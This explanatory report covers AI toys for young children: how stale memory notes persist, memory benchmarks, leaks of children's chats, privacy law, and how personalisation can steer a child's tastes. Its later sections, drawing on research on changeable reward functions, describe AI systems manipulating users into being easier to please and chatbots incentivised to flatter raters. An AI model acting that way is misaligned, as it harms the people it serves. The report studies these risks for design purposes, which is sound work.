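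## What to remember about a child, and for how long

A sliding window or a Kalman filter stores numbers that change a little with every choice a child makes. Toys and assistants built on language models also keep written notes, such as "loves dinosaurs", and an old note counts as much as a new one unless a designer makes notes expire.

### How a note reaches the conversation, and how it goes stale

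A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations, so the toy's software has to include anything it should remember about a child in the prompt, the text the model receives before each reply. The software adds stored notes to the prompt when they resemble what the child has just said, as in Gupta and Hsu's design.

Bondu's stuffed dinosaur seems to work in roughly this way. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) reports that he and a fellow security researcher found data on the company's servers showing that the toy's prompt included earlier conversations and a profile of the child. The stored data included the child's name and birth date, family members' names, likes and dislikes, and goals set by the parents.

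Suppose a four-year-old boy asks for dinosaurs in nine sessions out of ten, then switches to football stories. A discounted estimate of how often he asks for dinosaurs, with λ = 10/11, would fall from 90% to about 13% after 20 sessions without one. A written note would still read "loves dinosaurs", in the present tense, with no record of how often he asked or when he stopped. A model given that note in its prompt would have no basis for weighting it less than a note from yesterday. The search that retrieves notes usually ignores their age too, and in Gupta and Hsu's design each mistaken retrieval makes the dinosaur note last longer.

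A toy that has stored a boy's interest in dinosaurs may still bring them up every afternoon a year later, after he has lost interest. He can object, but he'll have to object again next time unless the software records it. If he goes along with the conversation, the software may count it as new evidence that he likes dinosaurs. The parents' app may also keep listing dinosaurs among his interests, which could lead a grandparent to buy him a book he no longer wants.

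### Tests of whether models keep up

PersonaMem, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether language models keep up with people whose preferences change. According to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026), 20 simulated people talk to a chatbot about subjects such as food, travel and therapy over 10, 20 or 60 sessions. The model then picks the most suitable reply to a new request. Some questions test whether it acknowledges the person's latest preference, and others test whether it can trace all the changes, according to *PersonaVLM* (2026).

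In *RGMem* (2025), a language model without a separate memory system scored 52% on PersonaMem, and the paper's own memory system scored over 22 points higher. Both scores may be too high, because *TransMem* (2026) found that a model can answer some of the questions from their wording alone, without consulting the person's history. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a successor to PersonaMem, has more than 1,000 simulated people, who reveal their preferences indirectly while asking for help with something else.

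LongMemEval, an older benchmark that *MemFold* (2026) uses in a 500-question version, includes facts that a person later updates. But its contradictions are explicit, and a child rarely announces that she has stopped liking something. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that nobody announces. In one example, a person who cycles to work mentions months later that he has broken his leg. He never says he has stopped cycling, but an assistant should no longer plan his week around a bike. Similarly, a girl might tell her toy that she gave all her dinosaurs to her cousin, without saying that she no longer likes them.

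The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, written by language models and checked by experts, with the two key conversations buried among unrelated ones. Each scenario comes with three queries:

1. A direct question: does this person still cycle to work?
2. A request with a false assumption: since this person cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
3. An ordinary request: can you suggest how I should commute this week?

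The table shows the share of replies that accounted for the change. Both memory systems, LightMem and CUPMem, use GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 22% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59% | 4% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22% | 2% | 23% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 0% | 6% | 9% |
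| LightMem | 37% | 1% | 16% | 18% |
| CUPMem | 90% | 77% | 38% | 68% |

Nearly every system failed on requests that contained a false assumption. Families often make such requests. For example, a grandmother might say "tell him a dinosaur story, he loves them" when the child has since lost interest in dinosaurs.

In most of its failures, LightMem did find the new information. For the direct questions, its search returned the new evidence in 78% of cases, but put the old evidence first in 88%. The problem began earlier, when the system stored the new evidence. It often retrieved the matching old entry at that point, but marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update, so it kept both the old and new versions.

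Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to update old notes when new information arrives. It looks for notes that the information might affect, including notes on other subjects, and decides whether to keep each one, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current state as unknown. This raised the overall score from 9% to 68% without changing the underlying model. The gain was smallest on ordinary requests, which would include "tell me a story". CUPMem scored 38% on these, well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro with no memory system. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) addresses this weakness by revising the draft reply to fit the recorded change. That raised a score on the same benchmark from 0.686 to 0.736, mainly through ordinary requests, but brought no gain on a harder set of cases.

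The newest models in Chao and colleagues' test date from March 2026, and current ones may well do better. PersonaMem and STALE have a deeper limitation for young children, because they use simulated people in mostly adult situations, and the latest evidence about those people is reliable. Every STALE scenario contains a real change, so the scores don't measure how often a system would discard a note that is still true. That error is the more likely one with a four-year-old, because one request for horses barely lowers the odds that trains are still her main interest. CUPMem's "unknown" label suits that request better than "replace".

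### What toys collect, and what has leaked

Notes about likes and dislikes are a small part of what these products hold. Common Sense Media lists voice recordings, transcripts, times and topics of use, analysis of emotional tone, and conclusions about a child's development and interests. According to a letter from Senator Blackburn's office (2026), Miko's privacy policy allows the company to collect data on "emotional states" and to keep biometric data for up to three years after a family last uses the product. If a child stops using the robot at four, the company could still hold her biometric data when she is seven.

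Outsiders have been able to reach children's conversations, or the toy's half of them, at three companies in 2026:

- **Bondu.** In January, Thacker and his colleague found that anyone with a Google account could log in to the company's internal console and read children's transcripts. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) puts the number at about 50,000 chats. Bondu took the console offline within ten minutes of receiving the detailed report, and told the researchers that its logs showed no other unauthorised access.
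- **Miko.** Staff of two US senators found the robot's spoken replies to children on a public server, thousands of them at least, going back to December 2025. The replies often included names and details of the conversation, so half a conversation was enough to identify a child. Miko removed the data after the senators wrote to it, according to *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Blumenthal's office.
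- **Energize Lab.** TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, published in October. A researcher could read 13 million conversations with the company's Eiliko robots, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children. He could also rewrite a robot's memory. After he did so, a reporter's robot called her by the wrong name and told her that her parents had died in a car accident.

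The Eiliko case adds a risk separate from secrecy. A toy's memory shapes what the toy tells a child, so anyone who can edit that memory can influence what the toy says.

Bondu automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, so they could no longer leak. For the transcripts that the researchers found, it either had no such limit or had one too long to protect them.

### What the law requires

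The US children's privacy rule, COPPA, covers online services that collect personal information from children under 13. The amended version, the Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. A company must now publish a written policy that states why it keeps children's information and when it will delete it. The rule explicitly prohibits keeping the information indefinitely (DLA Piper, 2025). It sets no maximum period (The Toy Association, *Updated COPPA Rule Requirements Take Effect April 22*), so each company chooses its own and must be able to justify it.

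In Gupta and Hsu's system, every retrieval extends a note's life, so a note in regular use has no date by which it must be deleted. A company using this design would need to add one. Mondaq's *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* explains that training AI models does not count as integral to a service, so a parent's consent to the toy does not cover sharing a child's conversations for training.

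The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, reaches a similar result through general principles. Article 5 limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose and lets them keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Where an online service relies on consent, Article 8 requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though member states can lower that age to as little as 13. Article 9 protects health data, such as a child's allergy, more strictly than a preference, such as a liking for trains. Under the regulation's preamble, children should not be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. This would hardly cover the choice of a bedtime story, but it might cover a tutor's decision to put a child in a lower reading group at school.

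Britain's rules are more specific about personalisation. The Children's Code, from the UK data protection regulator, applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, including connected toys. It came into force on 2 September 2020, with a year for companies to conform. Profiling should be off by default unless the company can show a compelling reason to have it on, taking account of the child's best interests. A company should also keep only the data it needs for the parts of the service that a child is actively and knowingly using. Compiling a list of a child's likes in the background, for a feature nobody has switched on, seems to conflict with that limit.

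Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, but only if they materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An outdated note about a child's interest in dinosaurs would fall far short of that threshold, but a toy might meet it if it used what it had stored about a child's fears to stop her from putting it away.

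### Long memory or short

The main argument for a long memory is continuity. A child can carry on with yesterday's story, a tutor doesn't have to retest her reading every week, and a toy won't tell her the same joke each afternoon. A few facts also matter for safety. A toy that forgot a child's nut allergy, for example, could suggest biscuits that contain nuts.

But a toy can provide much of this continuity without a profile of the child. It can avoid repeating jokes by keeping a list of the ones it has told, and it can continue a story by saving the last chapter. These records describe what the toy did, so they stay accurate when the child's tastes change. They also reveal less about her than a list of her likes would, provided the software keeps her own words out of them.

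Remembering what a child says for only a short time limits the harm from outdated notes and leaks. It may also weaken the child's bond with the toy, which many parents don't want. Common Sense Media counts remembering earlier conversations among the features that create emotional attachment, and in its survey 56% of parents explicitly did not want an AI toy to be a companion. In the same survey, 42% wanted toys to save no data, 27% were comfortable with saved data if they could view and delete it, and 19% were comfortable only if it stayed on the device.

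The benefits of a long memory are plausible, but there is little evidence for them in young children, and data leaks have already happened. If a product forgets a favourite, the child usually just has to ask for it once more. On balance, a product for this age group should delete its notes about a child by default and keep only those it has a good reason to keep.

### An expiry date for every note

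To make an exception, the software should store each note with its date, its source, how soon the fact is likely to change, an expiry date, and a rule for reconfirming the fact. It should also record evidence where it can, because "asked for trains in 6 of 8 sessions in March" is easier to recognize as out of date than "loves trains".

For an interest, the timescale gives a rough expiry date. Suppose interests of a certain kind last *L* months on average and are equally likely to end at any time. The chance that one is still going after *t* months is e^(−t/L). To reconfirm a note when that chance falls to *p*, the software should wait

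t = L × ln(1/p)

months. With *p* at 75%, a lesser interest that lasts about two months needs a check after two and a half weeks, and a main interest that lasts 11 months needs one after about three months.

The procedure might treat four notes as follows. The periods for the allergy and the reading level are judgements, and a designer should adjust them.

| Note | Date and source | Timescale | Expiry | How to reconfirm |
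|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy | The day a parent entered it | Years | Review after one year | Ask the parent, never the child |
| Reading level | The latest exercises in the tutor | Weeks to months | Six weeks without an exercise | A short check with an easy passage and a harder one |
| Today's favourite song | The child's request | Hours | End of the session | None; she can ask again |
| Love of trains | Dates and counts of the child's requests | Weeks at first, perhaps months | Two and a half weeks, then three months | She asks for trains unprompted, or picks them from a menu |

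The allergy is the only note that is dangerous to forget and nearly harmless to keep too long. The software should apply it as a fixed rule to every suggestion about food, because a search of its notes might miss the allergy when a child says "let's bake something". A four-year-old saying "I like peanuts now" must not change the rule. If the parent doesn't answer the yearly review, the toy can stop suggesting food altogether and then safely delete the note. Many toys never need to talk about food, and those shouldn't collect the note at all.

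A reading level is an estimate, so the tutor should overwrite it after each exercise and keep only the history it needs to measure progress. The estimate can become too low as a child improves. If the tutor offers only easy passages, she has no chance to show her improvement, so the check includes a harder passage.

The AI doesn't need to save a note about the song. Knowing that "again!" means the song about the bus is useful during the session but nearly worthless by the next day.

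What the software does when a note about trains expires matters as much as the expiry date. It should treat the interest as unknown, neither bringing up trains first nor avoiding them, and delete the note if nothing confirms the interest within a few more weeks. It could instead keep a dated note in the past tense. *PACMI* (2026), which covers the reuse of outdated memories, counts an old fact as an error only when a reply presents it as current, so "you used to love trains" is fine by that standard. But a toy has little need to say this, and a parent who wants a record of a child's old interests can keep a better one.

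If the girl confirms the interest, the software moves the date forward, and after several confirmations it can switch to the three-month interval. Retrieving the note doesn't count as confirmation. Nor does an answer she gives after the toy brings up trains, because a four-year-old will often talk happily about whatever someone else brings up.

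## Avoiding steering what a child comes to like

A girl who talks happily about trains because her toy brought them up may come to like trains more as a result. This influence can make a system's predictions better. A system that can't keep up with a child's changing preferences can still predict them well if its own offers stop them from changing. This can happen even if no designer intends it, because software that tunes itself for accuracy will tend to keep offering the same things if doing so makes children's choices steadier.

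### How a wrong guess can come true

Suppose the girl would pick horses over trains 60% of the time, but her toy's profile wrongly lists trains as her favourite. The toy opens every session with a train story and then asks whether she wants trains or horses next. Suppose also that each opening story moves her chance of answering "trains" a tenth of the way towards 90%:

new chance = old chance + 0.1 × (90% − old chance)

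| Opening train stories so far | Chance that she picks trains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 84% |

The toy always predicts trains, so the right-hand column also shows its accuracy. Its prediction starts out wrong but becomes correct after three stories, and after twenty it is right 84% of the time, even though the toy has learned nothing. A toy that correctly predicted horses from the start and left her preference alone would be right only 60% of the time. An engineer who compared the two accuracy scores would therefore choose the toy that started out wrong and changed what she liked.

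The steered child also looks easier to learn, because software needs far fewer sessions to identify a favourite that a child picks consistently.

The numbers are invented. Repetition can also reduce interest. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) contrast positive feedback loops, in which recommendations make people's views more extreme, with boredom, in which similar recommendations put people off. A toy that told only train stories might make a child lose interest in trains.

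A feedback loop can also distort the system's record of what a child likes without changing her preferences. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) simulated a film recommender that kept adding its own recommendations to users' profiles. Women's profiles drifted towards the average of the whole population, in which men had supplied most of the ratings, but only the system's record of the women's taste had changed. Similarly, a toy's log can fill up with trains because the toy keeps telling train stories, even though the girl would still choose horses if asked.

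### Evidence that offers change preferences

One of the most direct demonstrations that preferences can be deliberately changed comes from adults. In *Some Determinants of Changes in Preference Over Time*, Hanley, Iwata and Roscoe (2006) repeatedly assessed the leisure preferences of ten adults with developmental disabilities over three to six months. By the researchers' count, preferences stayed fairly stable for 80% of them. The researchers then tried to change two participants' rankings, and preferences shifted systematically. They gave long daily access to favourite items to weaken those preferences, and paired unpopular items with social rewards and food to strengthen preferences for them.

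Two people are too few to show how large such shifts usually are. But a toy does things similar to both methods. It gives a child long access to a favourite, and if it cheers whenever she mentions trains, it pairs trains with attention.

Much of the research on repeated exposure in children concerns food. In *Tiny Tastes*, a randomised trial described in *Eating Veggies Is Fun!*, children aged 4 to 6 ranked six vegetables, and each child then got 12 small tastes of the one they had ranked fourth. After three weeks, their liking for it had risen more than in a group that had no tastings, and the gain lasted at least three months. Children who got stickers or praise for tasting gained no more than children who got neither. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* found good evidence for repeated exposure in six of seven papers.

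Pictures and conversation can have some of the same effect, and they are closer to what a talking toy offers. Heath, Houston-Price and Kennedy (2014), in *Let's look at leeks!*, asked parents to read their toddler a picture book about one fruit or vegetable every day for two weeks. When 119 toddlers then saw that food beside a similar one for seven seconds, they looked at the food from the book about half a second longer. In a second experiment, toddlers could eat the vegetable from their book or a comparison vegetable, and the researchers scored how much they ate of each from 0 (none) to 4 (the whole portion). Toddlers who had been unfamiliar with both vegetables beforehand averaged 2.0 for the one in the book and 1.0 for the other. Those who had already liked both averaged 2.2 and 1.9.

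Repeated exposure to familiar things can reduce their appeal. Heath and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two weeks of pictures of carrots and sweetcorn made toddlers less likely to taste them. *A Food-Based Science, Technology, Engineering, Arts, and Mathematics Learning Program* ran 16 activities with four vegetables over ten months, and the preschoolers' liking for those vegetables fell. Their teachers thought the children were tired of the repetition. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking generally rises with exposure and then falls. It found this pattern for visual material, including pictures, but not for sounds, so the pattern may not apply to spoken stories.

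If children come to like story topics the way they come to like vegetables, a toy has the most influence on whether they like topics that are new to them. For an 18-month-old, a great many topics are new.

### Choosing can change a preference too

Even a neutral question can shift what a child likes. In *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice* (Egan, Bloom and Santos, 2010), 96 four-year-olds saw three plastic toys that differed only in colour. The experimenter hid two of them in one stocking and the third in another. Half the children reached into the first stocking and chose a toy without looking, while the other half took whichever toy the experimenter had moved to the top. Each child then chose, again without looking, between the toy left in the first stocking and the one in the second. Of the children who had made the first choice themselves, 67% avoided the toy they had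 left behind, compared with 35% of the others.

Hiding the toys in stockings addresses an objection to earlier experiments. If a child can see the toys and picks A over B because she already likes A more, her full ranking must be A-B-C, A-C-B or C-A-B. In two of those three, she also likes C more than B. If the rankings were equally common, two thirds of children would reject B again in favor of C even if choosing had changed nothing. A blind pick can't reveal an existing preference, so the expected share falls to half. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the field's methods, calls the blind design elegant but says other shortcomings make the findings hard to interpret.

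Studies disagree about the age at which choosing a toy starts to change how much a child likes it. In *Cognitive dissonance from 2 years of age* (Grosse Wiesmann, Kampis and colleagues, 2022), 200 children aged 16 to 36 months made a blind choice between two toys. Children over 26 months came to prefer the toy they had picked and avoid the one they had discarded, but younger children did not. However, *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments with 189 infants, who did come to like toys less after passing them over. This effect vanished when researchers chose the toy for the baby, according to Medical Xpress (2020). The results may differ because infants find a blind choice too hard to follow.

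A preference assessment can therefore alter the preference it measures. A girl who picks trains over horses on a whim may like horses slightly less the next time and pick trains again, and the software will then count two picks for trains. These experiments did not track favourites over months, so the effect may be short-lived. Still, a toy should keep offering the option a child turned down.

Withholding something can make a child want it more. Gadaire, McGarry and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Psychological Reactance and the Dynamics of Preference in Children*, using items that three participants liked about equally. For 60 to 75 days, the researchers gave the participants free access to some items, kept others out of sight, and repeatedly showed them others and then took them away. All three came to prefer the items that were taken away. A toy that keeps mentioning a story the family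 would have to pay to unlock may likewise make the child want that story more.

### What recommenders add

Evidence from recommenders is less direct. In *SimUSER* (2025), a language model simulated 50 users browsing a film service that recommended only action and horror. The simulated users came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages. This shows how the model imitates people, but not whether people's tastes would shift.

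*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. Similarly, if a toy promoted a railway film for a week, children's requests during that week would enter their profiles, and the toy could keep suggesting trains long after the film had left cinemas. However, the experiment measured engagement, and people can spend longer on something without liking it more.

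None of these studies involved an AI toy telling stories to a child, so they can't show how strong a toy's influence would be. But they make it hard to assume it has none, and a designer who assumes this will mistake every effect of the toy for the child's own preferences.

### A decision process in which the person can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem mathematically. Engineers usually describe an AI system's choices with a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next situation, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes, which amounts to assuming that the user's preferences don't either.

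The modified version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

*S* is the set of situations, *A* is the set of actions, and Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in. R_θ is the score a person in state of mind θ gives a step. The rule *T* gives the chance of each next situation and state of mind, so an action can change the person as well as the situation. A system influences someone if their state of mind develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

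In a small example with invented scores, a girl starts with wide tastes and finds trains dull. One train story makes her love trains for the next session, and a story on any other topic returns her to the wide tastes she would have had without the toy.

| Her tastes | Score for a train story | Score for a story on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 6 |
| Train-loving | 10 | 2 |

A child with wide tastes would not want a toy to turn her into a train lover, but she would approve of the change once she loved trains. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous, because no single way for the AI to behave is best under all of the person's possible reward functions.

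Some apparent changes of mind aren't changes in what a person likes. Carroll and colleagues think satiation generally shouldn't count as a change in someone's reward function. A person who has eaten breakfast, for example, hasn't stopped liking breakfast.

### How far ahead the system looks

A system's optimisation horizon is the number of future steps over which it adds up rewards. Suppose the toy tries to maximise the girl's enjoyment as she feels it at each session. A train story scores 1 in the first session and 10 in each later one, because she has come to like trains. Another topic scores 6 every time. Trains therefore total 1 against 6 over one session, 11 against 12 over two, and 21 against 18 over three. The toy leaves her tastes unchanged if its horizon is one or two sessions, and turns her into a train lover if its horizon is three or more.

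Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, influencing the person becomes optimal over a long enough horizon.

A short planning horizon helps in two ways. The system can't carry out plans that take longer than its horizon, and it has less time to make up the reward it loses while changing someone. But a short horizon also leaves out damage that arrives later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which wins a click today and loses the reader's trust afterwards. A toy that promises "the most amazing train ever" and then tells an ordinary story would score well on each request while teaching the child to ignore its promises. A short horizon also doesn't undo past influence. If the girl already loves trains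 when she arrives, a toy that plans only for today will choose trains every day, because the 10 for trains is higher than the 2 for the alternative.

### Eight ways to define serving the child

Changing the horizon leaves open whose scores should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, which they call notions of alignment.

| Notion | Whose scores count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
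| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to turn the person into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence pays even more, because earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in early preferences and leave the later person unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | It gives up on helping them develop better, and can still permit unwanted influence |
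| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that their preferences develop as they would have anyway | It may allow little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Influence that pays at once remains, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to make that judgement, and the system may still push the person away from it |
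| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become; each must find the system at least as good as none | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Some of these notions already describe existing products, though nobody chose them. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished replies come closest to final reward, and this training creates an incentive to flatter the rater. A toy built on such a chatbot could flatter children too.

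Over 20 sessions with the girl, trains get a higher total real-time reward than other topics, 191 compared with 120. The first train story scores 1 and the other nineteen score 10 each.

Initial reward looks safer because her starting tastes score twenty train stories at only 20, but that score depends on when the software first measures her tastes. If it does so in a week when she loves trains because her father has been reading her train books, trains will score 10 permanently, and the toy will pull her back to them whenever she begins to lose interest. Initial reward can even push people toward a life they will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's great ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep him writing poems.

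ParetoUD allows influence only if every version of the person would accept it. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", and "Pareto" means that the system picks an acceptable policy that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. This rule is very strict if the toy can choose only between trains and other topics, and other topics count as doing nothing. One train story in 20 sessions would lower the total, as scored by the child's wide tastes, from 120 to 115, so the toy could never tell one, even if she begged.

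The criterion becomes more useful when there is a story that both versions of her would enjoy. Say the toy can also tell a story about a horse that travels by train, which scores 7 by her wide tastes and 5 by her train-loving ones. Twenty of these total 140 and 100, compared with 120 and 40 for other topics, so both versions gain. Replacing one with a pure train story lowers the wide-tastes total by 6, so the toy can tell at most three of those and keep that total above 120.

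All of this assumes full knowledge of how her possible future selves would score the toy's stories. Carroll and colleagues make that assumption deliberately, and find no neat solution even then. A toy company has nothing like that knowledge, so rather than program ParetoUD as a formula, it would do better to have its designers ask whether the girl with wide tastes and the girl who loves trains would both be glad of what the toy is doing.

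### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or make moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. Designers can at least start from settled preferences when the user is an adult, but with a four-year-old, four kinds of preference compete, and some of them belong to people who aren't present.

The case for satisfying a child's present wishes is that what she experiences now matters, so a story she enjoys at four is worth something even if it does her no good at thirty. But if the system can change her wishes, satisfying them is too easy a standard. A toy could meet it by getting her to love trains and then giving her stories about trains.

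An adult's approval of her childhood interests can't show which ones a toy should have encouraged, because the toy will have helped shape what she likes. She has some claim to decide, since she will live with the results and will know far better than a four-year-old which early interests were worth having. But if the toy turned her into a train enthusiast, she may look back on this with pleasure, and she might have been just as pleased if it had encouraged an interest in horses instead.

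Parents have a strong claim to decide for a child who can't, because somebody has to, and they usually know her best and care about her most. They also see the rest of her life, which the toy can't. Still, their wishes aren't final. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) ties the right to raise a child to the child's own best interest, and concludes that parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think. A father who wants the toy to talk his son out of liking dolls is using his authority as a parent, but not obviously for the boy's sake.

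The philosopher Joel Feinberg offered another approach in his 1980 paper on the child's right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains it through Feinberg's comparison with a trustee, who holds certain rights for the child until she can use them. The trustee protects those rights partly from her parents and partly from the child herself. The aim is to send her into adulthood "with as many opportunities as possible". The approach is very appealing because nobody has to guess which adult she will become.

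Millum, in *No right to an open future*, objects that there is no compelling argument for a distinct right of this kind. He argues that any justified claims made in its name already follow from the child's interests or from other uncontroversial rights. In practice, no upbringing keeps every option open, because time spent at the piano is time not spent on football. A year of train stories would also be unlikely to close off a career.

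These positions conflict more over a year of stories than over a single one. If the girl asks for a train story tonight, her present wish should settle it, because one story won't determine her future. But if the toy steadily narrows what she hears about over a year, her wider interests should count for more, whether or not anyone calls them a right, because she can't notice the narrowing or object to it. Parents are best placed to look after those interests, as long as they can see what is happening.

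### When shaping is acceptable

Every parent and teacher shapes what children like. A mother who takes her son to the beach every summer is probably making him fond of the sea, and a good teacher tries to make children like reading. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational product. A rule against all influence would therefore ban good tutors too.

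Still, a toy's influence differs from a mother's. She knows roughly what she is encouraging, other adults can see it and argue with her, and she gains little if her son becomes predictable. A toy's influence can come from a ranking rule that nobody at the company has thought about, affect thousands of children at once, and earn the company money if it keeps them playing.

It seems acceptable for a system to shape what a child likes if the company can name a benefit to her that doesn't depend on her using the product more, and would be willing to tell her parents what the system is doing. The child should also be able to turn away without the toy acting hurt or locking anything, and emotional pressure to stay is a problem in itself. A tutor that regularly includes poems among a boy's dinosaur books because his parents and teacher want him to try them would be acceptable if he can skip the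 poems. A toy that starts with trains every day because this makes its predictions about a girl more accurate would not be, since nobody could explain to her parents how she benefits.

A design team can ask whether the company would keep a feature if it made children play less. If not, the benefit to the child probably isn't the real reason for it.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is a minimum amount of variety. Whatever the child's profile contains, the toy picks a fixed share of the stories it starts, say one in four, at random from topics outside her favourites. This minimum shouldn't apply to stories she asks for. Varied offers also help the software detect a new favourite. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) makes the similar point that varied content can improve a recommender's learning when it is uncertain what a user will engage with.

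A floor limits steering but does not prevent it, as the wrong guess about trains shows. Suppose one opening story in four is about horses, and each of those moves her chance of picking trains a tenth of the way towards 10%. In the long run her chance settles around 70%, compared with 90% if every opening story is about trains. That is an improvement, but 70% is still far above the 40% she began with. To hold her at 40%, more than six in ten opening stories would have to be about horses. A toy with a floor therefore still needs other checks.

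The company should also not reward its software for how long children play. That would reward the software for learning which preferences keep children playing and then producing them. Rewarding accurate predictions of a child's choices is safer, but as the train example shows, it can also reward the software for shaping those choices. To limit this, the software can count only the choices a child makes from a balanced menu before the toy has suggested anything that day, though this doesn't remove the influence of earlier sessions.

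Designers can look for unwanted influence before a product reaches children. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and three colleagues, trains a model to predict how a recommender would change its users' preferences. It compares the predicted changes with shifts the designers consider safe, such as those that random recommendations would produce, and penalises the recommender for departing from them. The penalised recommenders produced shifts much closer to the safe ones. The users were simulated, though, and the paper says the results may not carry over to real people. Using the method with children would also require data on how their tastes respond to what they are offered.

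After release, the best check is to compare children whose toy personalises with children whose toy doesn't. The company randomly gives some families, with their consent, a version that picks from the same stories without using a profile. After two or three months, the company offers every child the same free choice of topics. If far more children in the personalised group have kept the favourite they started with, or if they choose from a narrower range, personalisation has probably influenced what they like.

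Large companies already run such experiments. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one in which Netflix randomly divided users into eight groups of about a million each and, for five weeks, showed each group more of one kind of programme. A toy company could run an experiment with far fewer participants. If 60% of children would normally keep their first favourite and personalisation raised that to 70%, about 350 children in each group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

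The comparison group matters because children's tastes change during any study. Karagiannaki, Ritz and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, served daikon, a white radish, seven times to kindergarten children aged 3 to 6. Liking rose, but it also rose in a control group that tasted daikon only at the test sessions. Without that group, the researchers could have credited the seven servings with the whole increase. Similarly, a company might credit or blame its profile for a change the stories would have caused anyway. Since a toy without a profile still tells stories, the comparison measures the effect of personalising, not of owning the toy. Measuring the effect of owning it would require a group of children with no toy.

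Parents can catch some steering themselves if the app shows them what the toy has offered as well as what it has concluded. "Loves trains" gives them nothing to check. A month's record, as in this invented example, is much more useful:

| Topic | Stories the toy started | Stories she asked for | Suggestions she turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 17 | 2 | 6 |
| Horses | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Everything else | 2 | 3 | 0 |

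When the app shows a parent that the toy brings up trains more often than the child does, it should let the parent reset the profile or ask for a wider mix of topics. Parents will also need to block topics that frighten or upset their child. But they should not be able to remove the minimum variety and leave a single topic, because a parent can narrow a child's tastes just as a toy can.

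## Teaching through an interest that may not last

A toy that tells a girl a story about trains succeeds if she enjoys the story. A tutor that asks her to count the wagons is also meant to teach her to count to twenty, a skill she will need long after she has stopped caring about trains. So the tutor has to keep track of both what she can do and what she would like the exercises to be about, which change at very different speeds.

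### Keeping the skill apart from the theme

The safest design stores the child's skills separately from the theme of the exercises. A skill model holds the tutor's estimate of what the child can do, and the tutor updates it from her answers whatever the exercise was about. The theme is a setting that the tutor can change at any time without changing the skill model. If her interest shifts from trains to horses, the tutor has little information about the new interest but keeps its estimate of how well she counts.

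Each exercise then has a fixed part and a replaceable part. In a counting exercise, the fixed part might be four pictures, each with a row of objects, and the instruction to tap the row of fourteen. The objects can be wagons, horses or boats, but they stay in a row because a line of wagons is easier to count than horses scattered across a field. If the layout changed with the theme, the tutor could underestimate a child's counting skill because the new picture was harder.

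A common way to build the skill model is knowledge tracing, which the algebra software in Walkington and Bernacki (2018), *Personalizing Algebra to Students' Individual Interests in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, uses to decide which problem a pupil gets next. In the standard version, the software stores the probability that the pupil has learned a skill and updates it with Bayes' rule. Suppose a child who can count to twenty taps the right picture 75% of the time, since she sometimes slips, and a child who can't taps it 25% of the time by guessing. A right answer then multiplies the odds that she has the skill by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a wrong answer divides them by 3. After each session, the software also allows for what she may have learned from the practice:

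new probability = old probability + 0.1 × (1 − old probability)

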